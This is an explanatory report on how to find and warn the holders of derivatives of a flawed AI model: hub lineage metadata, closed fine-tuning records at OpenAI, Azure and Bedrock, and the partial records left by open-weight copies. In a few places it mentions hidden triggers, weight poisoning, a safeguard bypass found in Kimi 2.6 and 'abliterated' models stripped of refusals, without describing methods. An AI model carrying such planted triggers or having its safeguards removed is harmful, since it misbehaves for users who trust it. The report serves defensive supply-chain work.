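# Finding derivatives of a flawed AI model that public hubs do not show: private fine-tunes, hosted endpoints and embedded models

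## What public model hubs record and what they leave out

For most practical purposes, an AI model is its weights, the numbers (often billions) learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often take a base model that somebody else has trained and change it for their own purpose. The result is called a derivative. If someone later discovers a flaw in the base model, such as a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave or a safeguard that a simple trick can bypass, its derivatives may have the same flaw. Anyone who stores or runs a derivative (a holder) then needs a warning, and whoever sends it has to know that the derivative exists.

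A search for derivatives naturally starts at a hub, a public site where developers publish models and others download them. Hugging Face is the largest. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, counted 2,942,466 public model records there, 1,145,805 of them created in 2025. Declared derivatives have a hub page that names the base model, and finding them takes minutes. Undeclared derivatives have a page that doesn't name the base model in the field meant for it, and off-hub derivatives have no public page.

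### How one model descends from another

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then goes through more training, compression or merging. Sharing a design or some code with another model is not enough. For the purpose of a warning, an unchanged copy running under a new name should also count, since its holder is just as exposed to the flaw.

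The most common derivative is the fine-tune, which a developer makes by training the base model further on new data, such as a firm's past correspondence with customers. Updating every weight takes a lot of computing power, so many developers leave most of the weights fixed and train only a small set, called an adapter, which they can save as a small file that works only when loaded on top of its base. A quantized model is a compressed copy that stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for example 4 bits per number instead of 16, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Developers also merge models, typically by averaging their weights, so a merged model has two or more parents.

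Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, is a borderline case. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the ways of reusing a model. But imitation alone passes on no weights, so the small model falls outside the definition of a derivative used here, even though it could pick up a flaw from the large one.

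Whether outsiders can make derivatives of a model on their own machines depends on the developer publishing its weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and usually offers access through an endpoint, a network address that returns the model's output in response to requests. An endpoint can also serve an open-weight model, and its users still receive only the output, not the weights.

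### How a hub page shows a parent

Every model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a text file that the site displays as the model's page. At the top of the card is a block of structured fields, and one of these, base_model, is for the parent. In the example that Hugging Face's *Model Cards* gives, the publisher of a model built on Zephyr 7B Beta writes a single line:

`base_model: HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`

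The part before the slash is the account that owns the parent, and the part after it is the parent's name. The site uses this line to link to the parent's page and to let visitors filter for every model with the same base. It also sorts the relation into one of four types (fine-tune, adapter, quantized, merge), which it either infers or takes from the publisher. Fields like this are called lineage metadata. Someone who knows that a base model is flawed can open its page and see its declared derivatives by type.

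The field is optional, however. Some software tools fill in metadata when a developer uploads a model; otherwise the publisher has to do it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises publishers to use the field to link compressed copies to their originals, but experienced publishers still forget. In August 2024 davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed the missing line for a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Add base_model metadata*, to add the model to the tree. The line was added. That November the same employee suggested the same change for an Nvidia model in *Add base model metadata*, and Nvidia accepted it. Before these changes, a search through the field would have missed both models.

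### How much of the hub declares a parent

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) give the best recent count in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. To trace which models came from which for a licence audit, they collected the metadata of every model on Hugging Face as of 8 August 2025. Of 1,922,385 models, 568,496 (29.6%) had a base_model tag. The share was just over half that in July 2024, when Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) found that 117,245 of 760,460 models (15.4%) had a declared base model, as reported in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*. The hub has grown by another million records since the 2025 count, so that percentage may no longer hold.

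The remaining 70%, some 1.35 million models, include both undeclared derivatives and models with no parent. Stalnaker and colleagues' list of the most common model names illustrates this mixture. The most common, with 5,660 models, is ppo-LunarLander-v2, a small program that learns to land a simulated spacecraft. The researchers considered many such entries toy models, and models of this kind are normally trained from scratch. The list also includes distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-emotion, with 2,348 models, and bert-finetuned-ner, with 1,297, whose names indicate a parent regardless of what their owners entered in the base-model field. Jewitt and colleagues did not estimate how many untagged models are of each kind, so the 29.6% figure measures the share of models that declare a base, not the share that are derivatives.

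A good part of the gap comes from models without a model card, which have no fields in which to declare anything. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67.04% of Hugging Face models have a card. The two counts describe the hub at about the same size. If they are comparable, models without cards make up nearly half of the untagged ones.

Declared parents can also be wrong or out of date. Publishers refer to a parent by its readable name, which can change. Stalnaker and colleagues found 596 models that had been renamed. In 16,477 cases the publisher had left out the owner's account, which can make the parent ambiguous. For example, 39 other models shared the name roberta-base with the well-known one. The researchers could not match 2,501 declarations to any model they knew of. The parents may have been deleted, made private or renamed, they may never have been on the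 hub, or the publisher may have mistyped the name. The researchers also found 675 models listed as their own parent. A searcher should therefore look for the flawed model under its current, former and short names, and should treat a declaration that matches no known model as unresolved.

The field usually holds the immediate parent, so an investigator has to repeat the search for each child found, then for that child's children. Stalnaker and colleagues traced 53,151 chains from a root model to a last descendant. The median chain had four models and the longest had 40. If one publisher in the middle of a chain leaves the field blank, a search that starts at the root misses that model and everything below it, even if all the later publishers filled in the field correctly.

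Some undeclared derivatives can still be found, because publishers often mention the base model in the free text of the model card. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Podstawski (2026) tested this on 2,055 derivatives with known parents, using cards with the structured fields removed. A simple script that picked out model names from the remaining text found the correct base for 54.3% of them, and it was nearly always the first model mentioned. The rate is likely to be lower among undeclared derivatives, because the tested models already had their parentage on record and their publishers were probably more careful than average.

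Another trace of the starting model can appear in the configuration file, which describes how a model is built so that software can load it. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file of a model called rockchatbot. It contains "microsoft/DialoGPT-small" in a field where the software normally stores the place it loaded the starting model from. The same team looked for configuration files in 515,480 models and could retrieve a usable one for 61.9%. If neither the card nor the configuration file identifies the starting model, specialists can compare the weights for a fingerprint, a measurable pattern that points to it.

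### Derivatives that were never on a hub

All of this concerns models with a public page. If Hugging Face made the base_model field compulsory and checked every entry, it would have a complete account of the derivatives on its own site. Off-hub derivatives would be as hard to find as before, because they have no page to hold lineage metadata. Downloading open weights does not in itself oblige anyone to publish what they make from them. Better metadata and search would help with undeclared derivatives on the hub, but finding the rest requires records kept by another party.

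Off-hub derivatives come in four kinds. Private fine-tunes are models that a company, public body or individual has trained and kept for its own use. The owner may store them on its own servers, in rented storage, or even on a hub, in a private repository that the public listing omits. Cloud marketplace models are models that a large cloud platform offers its customers from a catalogue, often under a commercial arrangement with the model's developer. When a customer picks one, the platform sets up a copy or an endpoint.

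Inference providers are companies that specialise in running models, mostly open-weight ones, and selling access by the request. A provider may run the weights as the developer released them or compress them first to save money, and its customers see a model name and a price. Many of these models have a well-documented page on a hub, but the page describes the published file, not the copies that providers run. Embedded models ship inside an application, an operating system or a device such as a phone or a car, and the buyer may not know that the product contains a model.

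Public code gives some evidence of how widely models are used beyond the hub. Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and confirmed 167,959 projects whose code loads a model from Hugging Face. They could find these projects because the code was public and gave the model's full hub name. The same search would miss commercial software with closed code and projects that have copied the weights to their own disk and renamed them.

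The four kinds overlap. A bank's private fine-tune may run at an inference provider, and an embedded model may be a compressed copy of a private fine-tune. Derivatives of closed models are also generally absent from public hubs, but the developer's own service usually trains and hosts them, which greatly changes the chances of finding them.

### Whether a derivative has the flaw

A derivative of a flawed model may or may not have the flaw itself, since most ways of making a derivative change the model, and the change may remove the flaw, leave it alone or make it worse. Stalnaker and colleagues observe that developers use fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour, including to remove its safety protections. If fine-tuning can remove behaviour the original developer wanted, it can presumably remove a flaw too, though only by luck if nobody was trying to.

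There are also good reasons to expect derivatives to inherit flaws. Stalnaker and colleagues list weight poisoning (planting harmful behaviour in a model's weights) and malware hidden in weights among the dangers of reusing models. Ajibode and colleagues warn that users may inherit biases from parent models they do not know about. They also cite 2025 work by Hopkins and colleagues, which treated AI supply chains as networks and concluded that upstream choices, for instance on fairness, propagate downstream in complex ways. These arguments justify checking derivatives, but they do not establish how often a given flaw survives a given kind of fine-tuning.

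The evidence is firmer for the settings that accompany the weights. Ajibode and colleagues analyzed 317,133 language models and compared the configuration files of parents and children. Sixty-eight structural settings survived in every model. Child models had dropped 2,405 generic settings, often including temperature and top_k, which control how random the choice of each word is, and had added 751 that were more specific. A fault caused by a bad default temperature could therefore disappear in a child that kept the parent's weights, while a fault in the model's basic structure would be more likely to persist. The team compared which settings were present, not their values, so these findings only suggest where to look.

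When there are too many candidates to check, it seems sensible to start with the derivatives that have changed least. An unchanged copy has the flaw if the flaw is in the weights. A compressed copy has the same weights, rounded. An adapter leaves most of the base model's weights as they were, although the added part can mask or redirect what they do. Full fine-tunes and merges are harder to predict. An investigator can test a derivative with the inputs that exposed the flaw in the base model. If the flaw appears, the case is confirmed, but a derivative that passes may still have the flaw, because further training may have changed the wording that triggers it.

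### Four questions to ask of any derivative

Finding a candidate is only useful if someone can then act on it, and the party that knows about a derivative is often a different one from the party that can repair it. Four questions sort this out:

1. **Who holds the weights?** This is whoever has the file, which may be the maker, a company that runs models for others, or the owner of a device.
2. **Who can list it?** Someone may have a record that the derivative exists and what it came from. Having the file is no guarantee of this, as a file can arrive without its history.
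3. **Who can contact its users?** A maker may have a customer list, an account database or nothing.
4. **Who can change or stop it?** On a hub, the publisher can replace a file and the site can remove the page, but neither can touch the copies that people have already downloaded.

A software firm might fine-tune an open-weight model to summarise patients' notes, rent servers for it from a cloud platform and sell the service to hospitals. The firm can list the model and say what it came from, but the platform, whose machines hold the weights, may see only a customer renting servers. The firm can contact the hospitals, and the hospitals can contact the doctors who read the summaries. If the base model is found to be flawed, the firm can retrain or withdraw its version, and the platform can shut down the servers. The base model's developer can do none of this and may never have heard of the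 firm.

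## Closed fine-tuning services: listing every derivative

The software firm in the hospital example couldn't have tuned a closed model itself on rented servers, because it wouldn't have had the weights. It would have needed a fine-tuning service, which trains a customer's own version of a closed model and then runs it for that customer. OpenAI operates one for some of its GPT models. Amazon and Microsoft offer others through their cloud platforms for AI models, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry.

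The operator of a closed fine-tuning service can list every derivative on it and who holds each one. The model's developer can do this only if it also operates the service, and often it doesn't.

### Why the operator has a complete record

A customer uploads examples of the answers it wants and chooses a base model. The service runs the training on its own machines, saves the new weights in its own storage and gives the customer a name to use in requests, but no copy of the weights. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, manages and stores the models that customers tune on Bedrock, according to its *Encryption of custom models*. Under the terms in Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, customers cannot download a model they have tuned through its pay-as-you-go service.

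On a hub, publishers can leave the base_model field blank, but a fine-tuning service must know which base model to load and which account to bill, so it has both on record before the derivative exists. *Fine Tuning*, OpenAI's command reference, shows that each training job also has an identifier and a creation time, and that a customer can list its jobs with a single command. OpenAI holds every customer's job records and can presumably list them all the same way.

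The names of tuned models also include the name of the base model. OpenAI's retirement notices label tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano `ft-gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14`, which is "ft" for fine-tuned, followed by the base model and the date of that version. The name of an individual customer's model also begins with "ft" and the base. A company that isn't sure whether it has any tuned versions of a flawed model can therefore search its own code and settings for such names without waiting for OpenAI.

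Because the weights stay with the operator, every request to a tuned model passes through the operator's machines, and the operator can tell when a customer last used each model. AWS says the data Bedrock logs includes usage timestamps and account IDs.

### From a flawed base to a list of accounts

Someone working for the operator would go through roughly these steps:

1. Find the exact version of the base model. GPT-4o, for instance, has three dated versions, and a flaw may affect only one of them. A short name such as `gpt-4.1-nano` points to a dated version, so the search has to cover both names.
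2. Block new training jobs on that version. OpenAI's customers can pause a job and resume it later, so a job that began before the discovery could otherwise produce a new derivative after it.
3. Search the job records for the base and list every tuned model that came out of those jobs. One job can leave several checkpoints (versions saved during training), each of them ready to use.
4. Repeat the search for models tuned from the ones already found, and look for copies. Bedrock's customers have been able to tune an already tuned model since October 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. They can also copy some tuned models to other Regions, as AWS calls its geographic groups of data centres, and AWS's *Supported Regions and models for model copy* gives the permitted combinations.
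5. Group the models by account and add the date of last use.
6. Write to the account holders, starting with those whose models are in use.
7. Test the tuned models with the inputs that exposed the flaw in the base.
8. Shut off the models that show the flaw, or move their users to a repaired version.

The operator has the weights, so it can run the tests in step 7 without the customer's help. Microsoft already evaluates tuned models for harmful responses and logs only whether each one is fit to deploy. A test for a newly found flaw could work the same way, and nobody would have to read the customer's data.

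Encryption can prevent AWS from testing a derivative. A Bedrock customer may encrypt its tuned model with its own key and later withdraw AWS's access to that key, so Bedrock can't open the model. Bedrock presumably could not run the model either, so testing can wait, as long as AWS does it before the customer puts the model back into use.

Repair is harder than testing because repairing the base model does not repair its fine-tunes. Someone has to retrain them on the original examples. AWS doesn't store a customer's training data after the job finishes, so on Bedrock only the customer can supply it.

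To see how the order of contact works, suppose that an operator finds a hidden trigger in one of its closed models. Its records show 3,000 fine-tunes in 1,100 accounts. During the last month customers used 700 of them, in 260 accounts. (These figures are invented.)

The operator should message the 260 accounts first, because people are relying on those models now. These messages should go out before the tests have finished and tell customers that their version may have the flaw. The other 840 accounts can wait until the next day. Their fine-tunes and the unused ones in the 260 active accounts make up 2,300 of the 3,000, and the operator can suspend all of these immediately, without waiting for customers to reply. Few customers will notice, since nobody has used these models for a month.

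Meanwhile, the operator tests the 700 models. Suppose 500 respond to the trigger. If the flaw is dangerous, the operator shuts them off at once. If the flaw is only a nuisance, the operator can give their owners a shutoff date. The operator tells the customers with the other 200 that the test found nothing, which doesn't guarantee that their models are sound. It can test the 2,300 idle models last and lift the suspension on any that pass, if the customer wants them back.

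A month is a short window for judging whether a model is in use, because a firm that uses one only to prepare its quarterly accounts would look inactive for most of the year. Unless it had read the second batch of messages, it would discover the suspension only when it next needed the model. The number of requests is also an imperfect guide to whom to phone first. A hospital that uses a model to summarise scans may need a call before a firm whose far busier model writes product descriptions.

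### Retirements at OpenAI

The best public evidence that an operator can do all this comes from OpenAI's retirement of old models. To retire a base model together with its fine-tunes, a company has to find every fine-tune and be able to switch it off. The retirements described here were routine and were not prompted by a flaw, so they are not examples of flaw notification.

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never tuned a model have been unable to start. Since 2 July, organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days have been unable to create new training jobs. On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose that ability too. To apply the first two rules, OpenAI had to know which organisations had ever run a training job and when each had last used a tuned model. An investigator would need the same two records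 to list derivatives and rank them by recent use. OpenAI's reason for the closure was that customers need tuning less. In an email quoted by Tessl, a software company, it told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats.

Existing fine-tunes keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in April 2026 that it would remove the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 on 23 October. By mid-November these models had disappeared from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their removal on schedule but doesn't prove it. The next large shutdown is due on 14 January 2027 and covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions.

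To tell from these notices whether a derivative is still running, readers need to understand the terms. OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated or shut down. An active model has no announced retirement. A deprecated model has one, but customers can still use it until the shutdown date. After shutdown, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach it.

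In its notice about the end of self-serve fine-tuning, OpenAI promises that tuned models will stay available until their base model is "deprecated". By OpenAI's definition, GPT-4.1 has been deprecated since 14 October 2026, but its fine-tunes are due to run for three months after that date. OpenAI must mean "shut down", as a reply in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* pointed out. A searcher who took the notice literally would have assumed the GPT-4.1 fine-tunes were gone while customers were still using them.

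The other services use the same words differently. Microsoft even swaps their meanings between its documentation, where a "Deprecated" model still works, and its API, where a "Deprecated" model has stopped working. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* uses a different pair of terms.

| Where the label appears | Model on its way out but still running | Model no longer running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI documentation | Deprecated | Shutdown |
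| Microsoft Foundry documentation | Deprecated | Retired |
| Microsoft Foundry API | Deprecating | Deprecated |
| Amazon Bedrock documentation | Legacy | End-of-Life |

A model may still be available to some customers after it is shut down. OpenAI may give some developers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model past its shutdown date. On Bedrock, requests to a model past its end-of-life date fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's developer. An investigator should ask for the names of customers with such arrangements, since they may be the last ones running a flawed model.

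OpenAI did not always treat a base model and its fine-tunes alike when retiring them. An older edition of its *Deprecations* lists the shutdown on 4 January 2024 of every model that customers had tuned through the company's first fine-tuning interface. Anyone who still wanted such a model had to train a new one. But when OpenAI scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in September 2024, it exempted the fine-tunes, which stayed in service after the base was shut down. OpenAI now applies the same date to both, but someone tracing a fine-tune from those years can't infer its shutdown date from that of its base.

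Retirement notices would also need changes before they could serve as flaw warnings. OpenAI emails the customers who are actively using a model. That is enough for a retirement, because an unused model can lapse without harm, but a customer with an idle fine-tune could start using it again after a flaw is discovered. The usual notice period is also too long, at least six months for generally available models. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves a similar right to retire a model in an emergency if it finds a security problem.

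Closing fine-tuning limits what OpenAI could offer customers after warning them. From 6 January 2027, a self-serve customer whose fine-tune turns out to be flawed won't be able to train a replacement on a repaired base, and customers who failed the July test already can't. Both groups would have to switch to an untuned model or take their training examples to another service.

### When a cloud runs another company's model

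OpenAI's records cover the fine-tunes on its own service, but Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and lets customers tune them there. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote that "hundreds" of customers were using tuned versions of those two models. A list from OpenAI would probably include none of these Azure fine-tunes.

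The reason is that Microsoft hosts the models in its own environment, separate from any service that OpenAI operates, and doesn't make customers' prompts, outputs or training data available to OpenAI. Each fine-tune is for the exclusive use of the customer that made it. Microsoft has also described its AI platforms as having no runtime connections to the model developers. Microsoft could still tell OpenAI which customers have tuned a model, perhaps as part of the companies' commercial arrangements. But it hasn't promised customers that it does, and a developer in OpenAI's position should assume that it has to ask.

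According to AWS's *Data protection*, a developer that offers a model on Bedrock delivers it to AWS, which copies the software for running and training it into an account that only the Bedrock team controls. The developer can't enter this account, so it can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers. When a customer tunes a model, AWS trains a separate copy of the base made for that customer alone. This implies that the developer can't list the tuned copies itself, although AWS doesn't say so.

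The rule has held even where a developer had a safety reason to look. Anthropic requires customers to accept human review of their prompts and answers before they can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff do this review and Anthropic doesn't receive the content. Anthropic does learn the names of a few accounts, because it decides which customers may use its models without any data retention, but this doesn't give it a full customer list.

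This split on Bedrock affected very few of the base models that customers could tune. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one closed model from an outside developer, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The others were Amazon's own models and Meta's Llama models, whose weights are open, so their derivatives can be anywhere. Customers could tune Claude 3 Haiku only in the Oregon Region, and AWS retired the model there on 10 September 2026, while leaving the base available in several other Regions until November. If a flaw in Claude 3 Haiku came to light now, an investigator would ask AWS who had tuned it and whether any private arrangement had kept a tuned copy running.

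Amazon both develops its Nova models and operates the service where customers tune them, so it can match its base models to customer accounts. Google can do the same for Gemini models that customers tune through its Vertex AI cloud service. If a cloud also offers other developers' closed models for tuning, the investigator has to ask about each one separately.

Sometimes the developer runs the machines. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Anthropic hosts and runs the Claude models that customers buy through Foundry, while Microsoft provides the platform, deployment and billing. This is weaker evidence than product documentation, but it is enough to show that a cloud's brand on an endpoint doesn't settle who has the records, so it is better to ask who runs the machines.

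The split also means that derivatives can keep running elsewhere after the developer shuts a model down. Microsoft keeps tuned versions of several OpenAI models available for a year after it retires the base models, long after OpenAI will have shut down the tuned versions it hosts.

| Base model | Fine-tunes end at OpenAI | Fine-tunes end at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
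| GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |

The Microsoft dates come from its June 2026 schedule and may change again. In February, davevoutila gave 31 March 2027 for fine-tuned GPT-4o, six months earlier than the date in the table. Microsoft also lets existing customers keep training new versions of GPT-4o until at least April 2027, so the number of derivatives there can still grow after OpenAI removes the model from its own service.

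A developer that finds a flaw in a closed model should go through its own fine-tuning job records. On the same day, it should tell each cloud provider that runs the model exactly which version is affected, send the test inputs and ask the provider to follow the same steps. The provider can contact its customers itself, without revealing their names, and report how many fine-tunes it found, how many accounts it reached and how many models it shut off. Without those numbers, the developer can claim only that it has listed the derivatives on its own service.

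### Closed weights that leave the service

Everything so far depends on the weights staying with an operator. Some developers also install closed models on customers' own servers, typically for banks, governments and other organisations that can't send their data outside. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells its models this way, and Google offers Gemini on hardware inside customers' data centres. (Closed models that come as part of an operating system raise similar problems on a much larger scale.)

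In these cases the developer has a contract and a delivery record, so it knows who received which version. If the licence allows fine-tuning, the customer does it on its own machines. The developer learns of the fine-tunes only if the customer reports them or the installed software sends information back, which the software can't do on a network cut off from the internet. The developer can produce a complete list of licensees, but it must ask each of them for a list of fine-tunes, and the quality of the answer depends on the licensee's records. A contract clause requiring customers to keep such a list, and to answer requests for it within a set number of days, would be easy to add at signing.

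Weights on a customer's premises can also leak. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. After a leak, anyone can tune the model and pass it on, just as with open weights. The developer is slightly worse off than one that published its weights on purpose, because it has no official download page to provide even a rough count, and people who know they have a leaked copy have a reason to keep quiet about it.

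The operator's list also leaves out models trained on the closed model's answers. These don't count as derivatives here, but they may have picked up the flaw too. The operator may notice that an account has sent a huge number of varied requests, but it can't tell from this whether the customer trained a model on the answers, or where any such model is now.

Customers can also train one model on another's answers inside a service. Microsoft lets Azure customers store a deployed model's answers and, where its terms permit, use them to tune another model. If a customer used GPT-4o's answers to tune GPT-4.1 mini, the job record would list GPT-4.1 mini as the base, so a search for derivatives of GPT-4o would miss the tuned model. If imitation could pass on the flaw, such as a tendency to give wrong medical doses, the operator should also look for jobs whose training data came from the flawed model,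 as far as its records and promises to customers allow.

### Accounts and the people behind them

Even a complete list from a closed service identifies only account holders. The operator knows who pays for the fine-tune and whose credentials arrive with each request, but usually not who typed the question or read the answer. In the hospital example, the operator's records would show the software firm but not the hospitals. Some account holders are even further removed from the people using the model. A consultancy may have tuned the model for a client, or the account may belong to a relay, a reseller that passes on other companies' requests.

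Even the account holder's contact details can be poor. Microsoft sends retirement notices to the owners of subscriptions with active deployments. In a large company, the owner may be a central IT department that doesn't know which team uses the model. In a small one, it may be a contractor who has since left. Microsoft also posts advisories in Azure's service-health pages, where a team that relies on a tuned model can set up email or text alerts to receive the warning directly.

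An operator could ask its customers who their users are, but many would refuse, and some would break their own confidentiality promises by answering. It is more practical to make the warning easy to pass on. Along with the name of the affected fine-tune and its test result, the message can include a short notice in plain language for the software firm to forward to the hospitals, and a request that the firm confirm by a given date that it has done so. If the firm doesn't confirm, the operator can shut off the model the hospitals are using, even without knowing who they are.

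## Open weights: why no complete list exists and which partial records do

The provider of a closed model knows which accounts to contact, even when it can't see who reads the model's answers. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no such accounts, because people run the weights on their own machines. In 2026 the security company Mindgard found a way past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot but got no reply, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Moonshot could repair the copies it ran itself, but it couldn't have listed the copies and derivatives that other people were running.

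### Why one missing copy is enough

The argument has four steps:

1. Copying a model notifies nobody. The weights are an ordinary file, which its holder can put on another disk and run without an internet connection.
2. Every copy is as useful as the original. Its holder can copy it again, compress it or train it further, and so can whoever receives the result.
3. A log covers only what passes through the system that keeps it. A hub can log downloads from its own site, but not what people do with the file afterwards.
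4. One copy outside every logged system therefore makes every list incomplete, or at least impossible to confirm. Its holder may have made no derivatives or fifty, and no record shows which.

Suppose a university lab downloads a model from a hub and puts it on a shared drive. A student copies it to a laptop, joins a start-up and trains it there on customers' emails. The start-up then installs the new model at 40 client firms. The hub has counted one download. The start-up could name all 40 clients, but nothing in the hub's records would lead an investigator to the start-up, even though nobody hid anything.

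People other than the original developer often retrain open-weight models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. That count doesn't include unpublished models.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that open-weight models generally can't be centrally monitored, and that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. They add that an open model often goes through many rounds of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions.

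A model's large size can narrow the search. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes. Few organisations have the hardware to run a model that big, so an investigator might be able to contact most of those that do. But people can store a model they can't run, and a compressed copy needs less hardware. An investigator can't narrow the search this way for a model that fits on a laptop.

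An incomplete list can still be worth having, and several records each cover some of the copies.

| Record | What it captures | What it misses | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Requests for certain files on a hub page | Who made them, and all later copying | Anyone |
| Access lists | People who asked to download a restricted model | Mirror copies, and colleagues who share the file | The publisher of the page |
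| Names and notices required by a licence | Published models and products whose makers comply | Private use, and makers who ignore the licence | Anyone who comes across the model or product |
| Commercial agreements | Companies that signed one | Everyone else | The developer and the companies |
| Internet scans | Servers that answer requests from strangers | Servers behind a firewall | The scanning company and those it shares results with |

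### Download counts

Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads for the past 30 days, and its API also gives an all-time total. Neither figure measures how many people or organizations have a copy.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says that the site tracks a few files for each model, by default the configuration file, and counts every request for one of them as a download, including requests for information about the file that don't fetch it. A program that checks every morning whether its copy is up to date could therefore add a download a day. For the popular GGUF format, which packs a whole model into one file, the site instead counts every file, so someone who downloads all eight compressed versions from a model's page would add eight downloads.

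The download count can also be too low. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* explains that the count leaves out people who fetch the weights without requesting a tracked file.

Some downloads involve no user. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce this distortion, the study counted one download per user per day and, for many of its analyses, ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Even with these adjustments, its authors considered the figures "at best proxies" for real use.

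All-time download totals can even fall. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded the totals daily reported drops for several recent models. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post from Hugging Face's research-data group, yjernite writes that the site may identify some downloads as spam and remove them later, which could explain the drops. yjernite also lists VPNs, local caches and virtual machines with changing addresses among the things that affect the count.

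The more serious gap for anyone issuing a warning is that the download count doesn't identify who downloaded the model. In *Analytics for model downloads*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, James asked who was using his organisation's model, which had a million downloads. A reply on the company's behalf said that, for privacy reasons, it doesn't log which user downloads which model. The reply is undated and seems slightly at odds with the study's method, since counting one download per user per day requires some way to tell users apart. The study used anonymised counts, however, so its method doesn't show that Hugging Face has a list of names. An investigator who finds a serious flaw should still ask the company what it keeps and for how long.

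Organisations that download models don't get much more detail. According to Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, their administrators can see how much data each member has downloaded and when they last downloaded anything, but not which models. Hugging Face keeps the underlying data for 90 days. A firm that wants to know whether anyone on its staff has a flawed 140-gigabyte model could at least ask the members who have downloaded more than that.

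Download counts are more useful for comparisons. If a flawed model has 300 declared derivatives on the hub, their publishers can be contacted in rough order of downloads. A publisher can also check whether people are still downloading the flawed version after a warning. Publishers on paid plans can see each model's downloads over time, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*.

### Access lists and the copies that bypass them

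Some publishers do collect names. On Hugging Face, they can "gate" a model, requiring users to request access before downloading it. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must share their username and email address, and that the publisher can add questions, such as the user's company, country or intended use. Approval can be automatic or manual. The publisher can then download a report listing each person's name, username, email address and request date, and whether the request succeeded.

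This is the closest thing an open-weight developer has to a customer list, and the developer can also use it to send warnings. When a publisher resets a user's access, the user loses access to the files on the page, receives an email with a reason of up to 200 characters, and has to apply again. A developer that has replaced the flawed files could reset everyone's access and use the email to describe the flaw and direct users to the repaired version. Resetting access does not remove copies that users have already downloaded.

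Hugging Face grants access to individual users, never to whole organisations, so the list identifies people even though an organisation often needs the warning. If an engineer downloads a model for a hospital group and then changes jobs, the warning goes to the engineer. A required "company" field would help, but the publisher has to add it before people apply. An outside researcher can't read the list and has to ask the publisher to send the warning.

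Gating also covers only a small part of the hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that gated models, including Meta's Llama series, account for a little over 3.6% of downloads. Anyone who is granted access to a gated model can upload it again under another account. The publisher of that copy decides whether to gate it, and any new access list belongs to that publisher, not to the original developer.

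People commonly get models from mirrors. Many mirrors exist because a volunteer group converted a model to a format that runs better on certain hardware. Three of these groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in the same study. The study's ten most downloaded models from the year to August 2025 include a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 1B. People could download that copy without going through Meta's page, so Meta's list may not include them.

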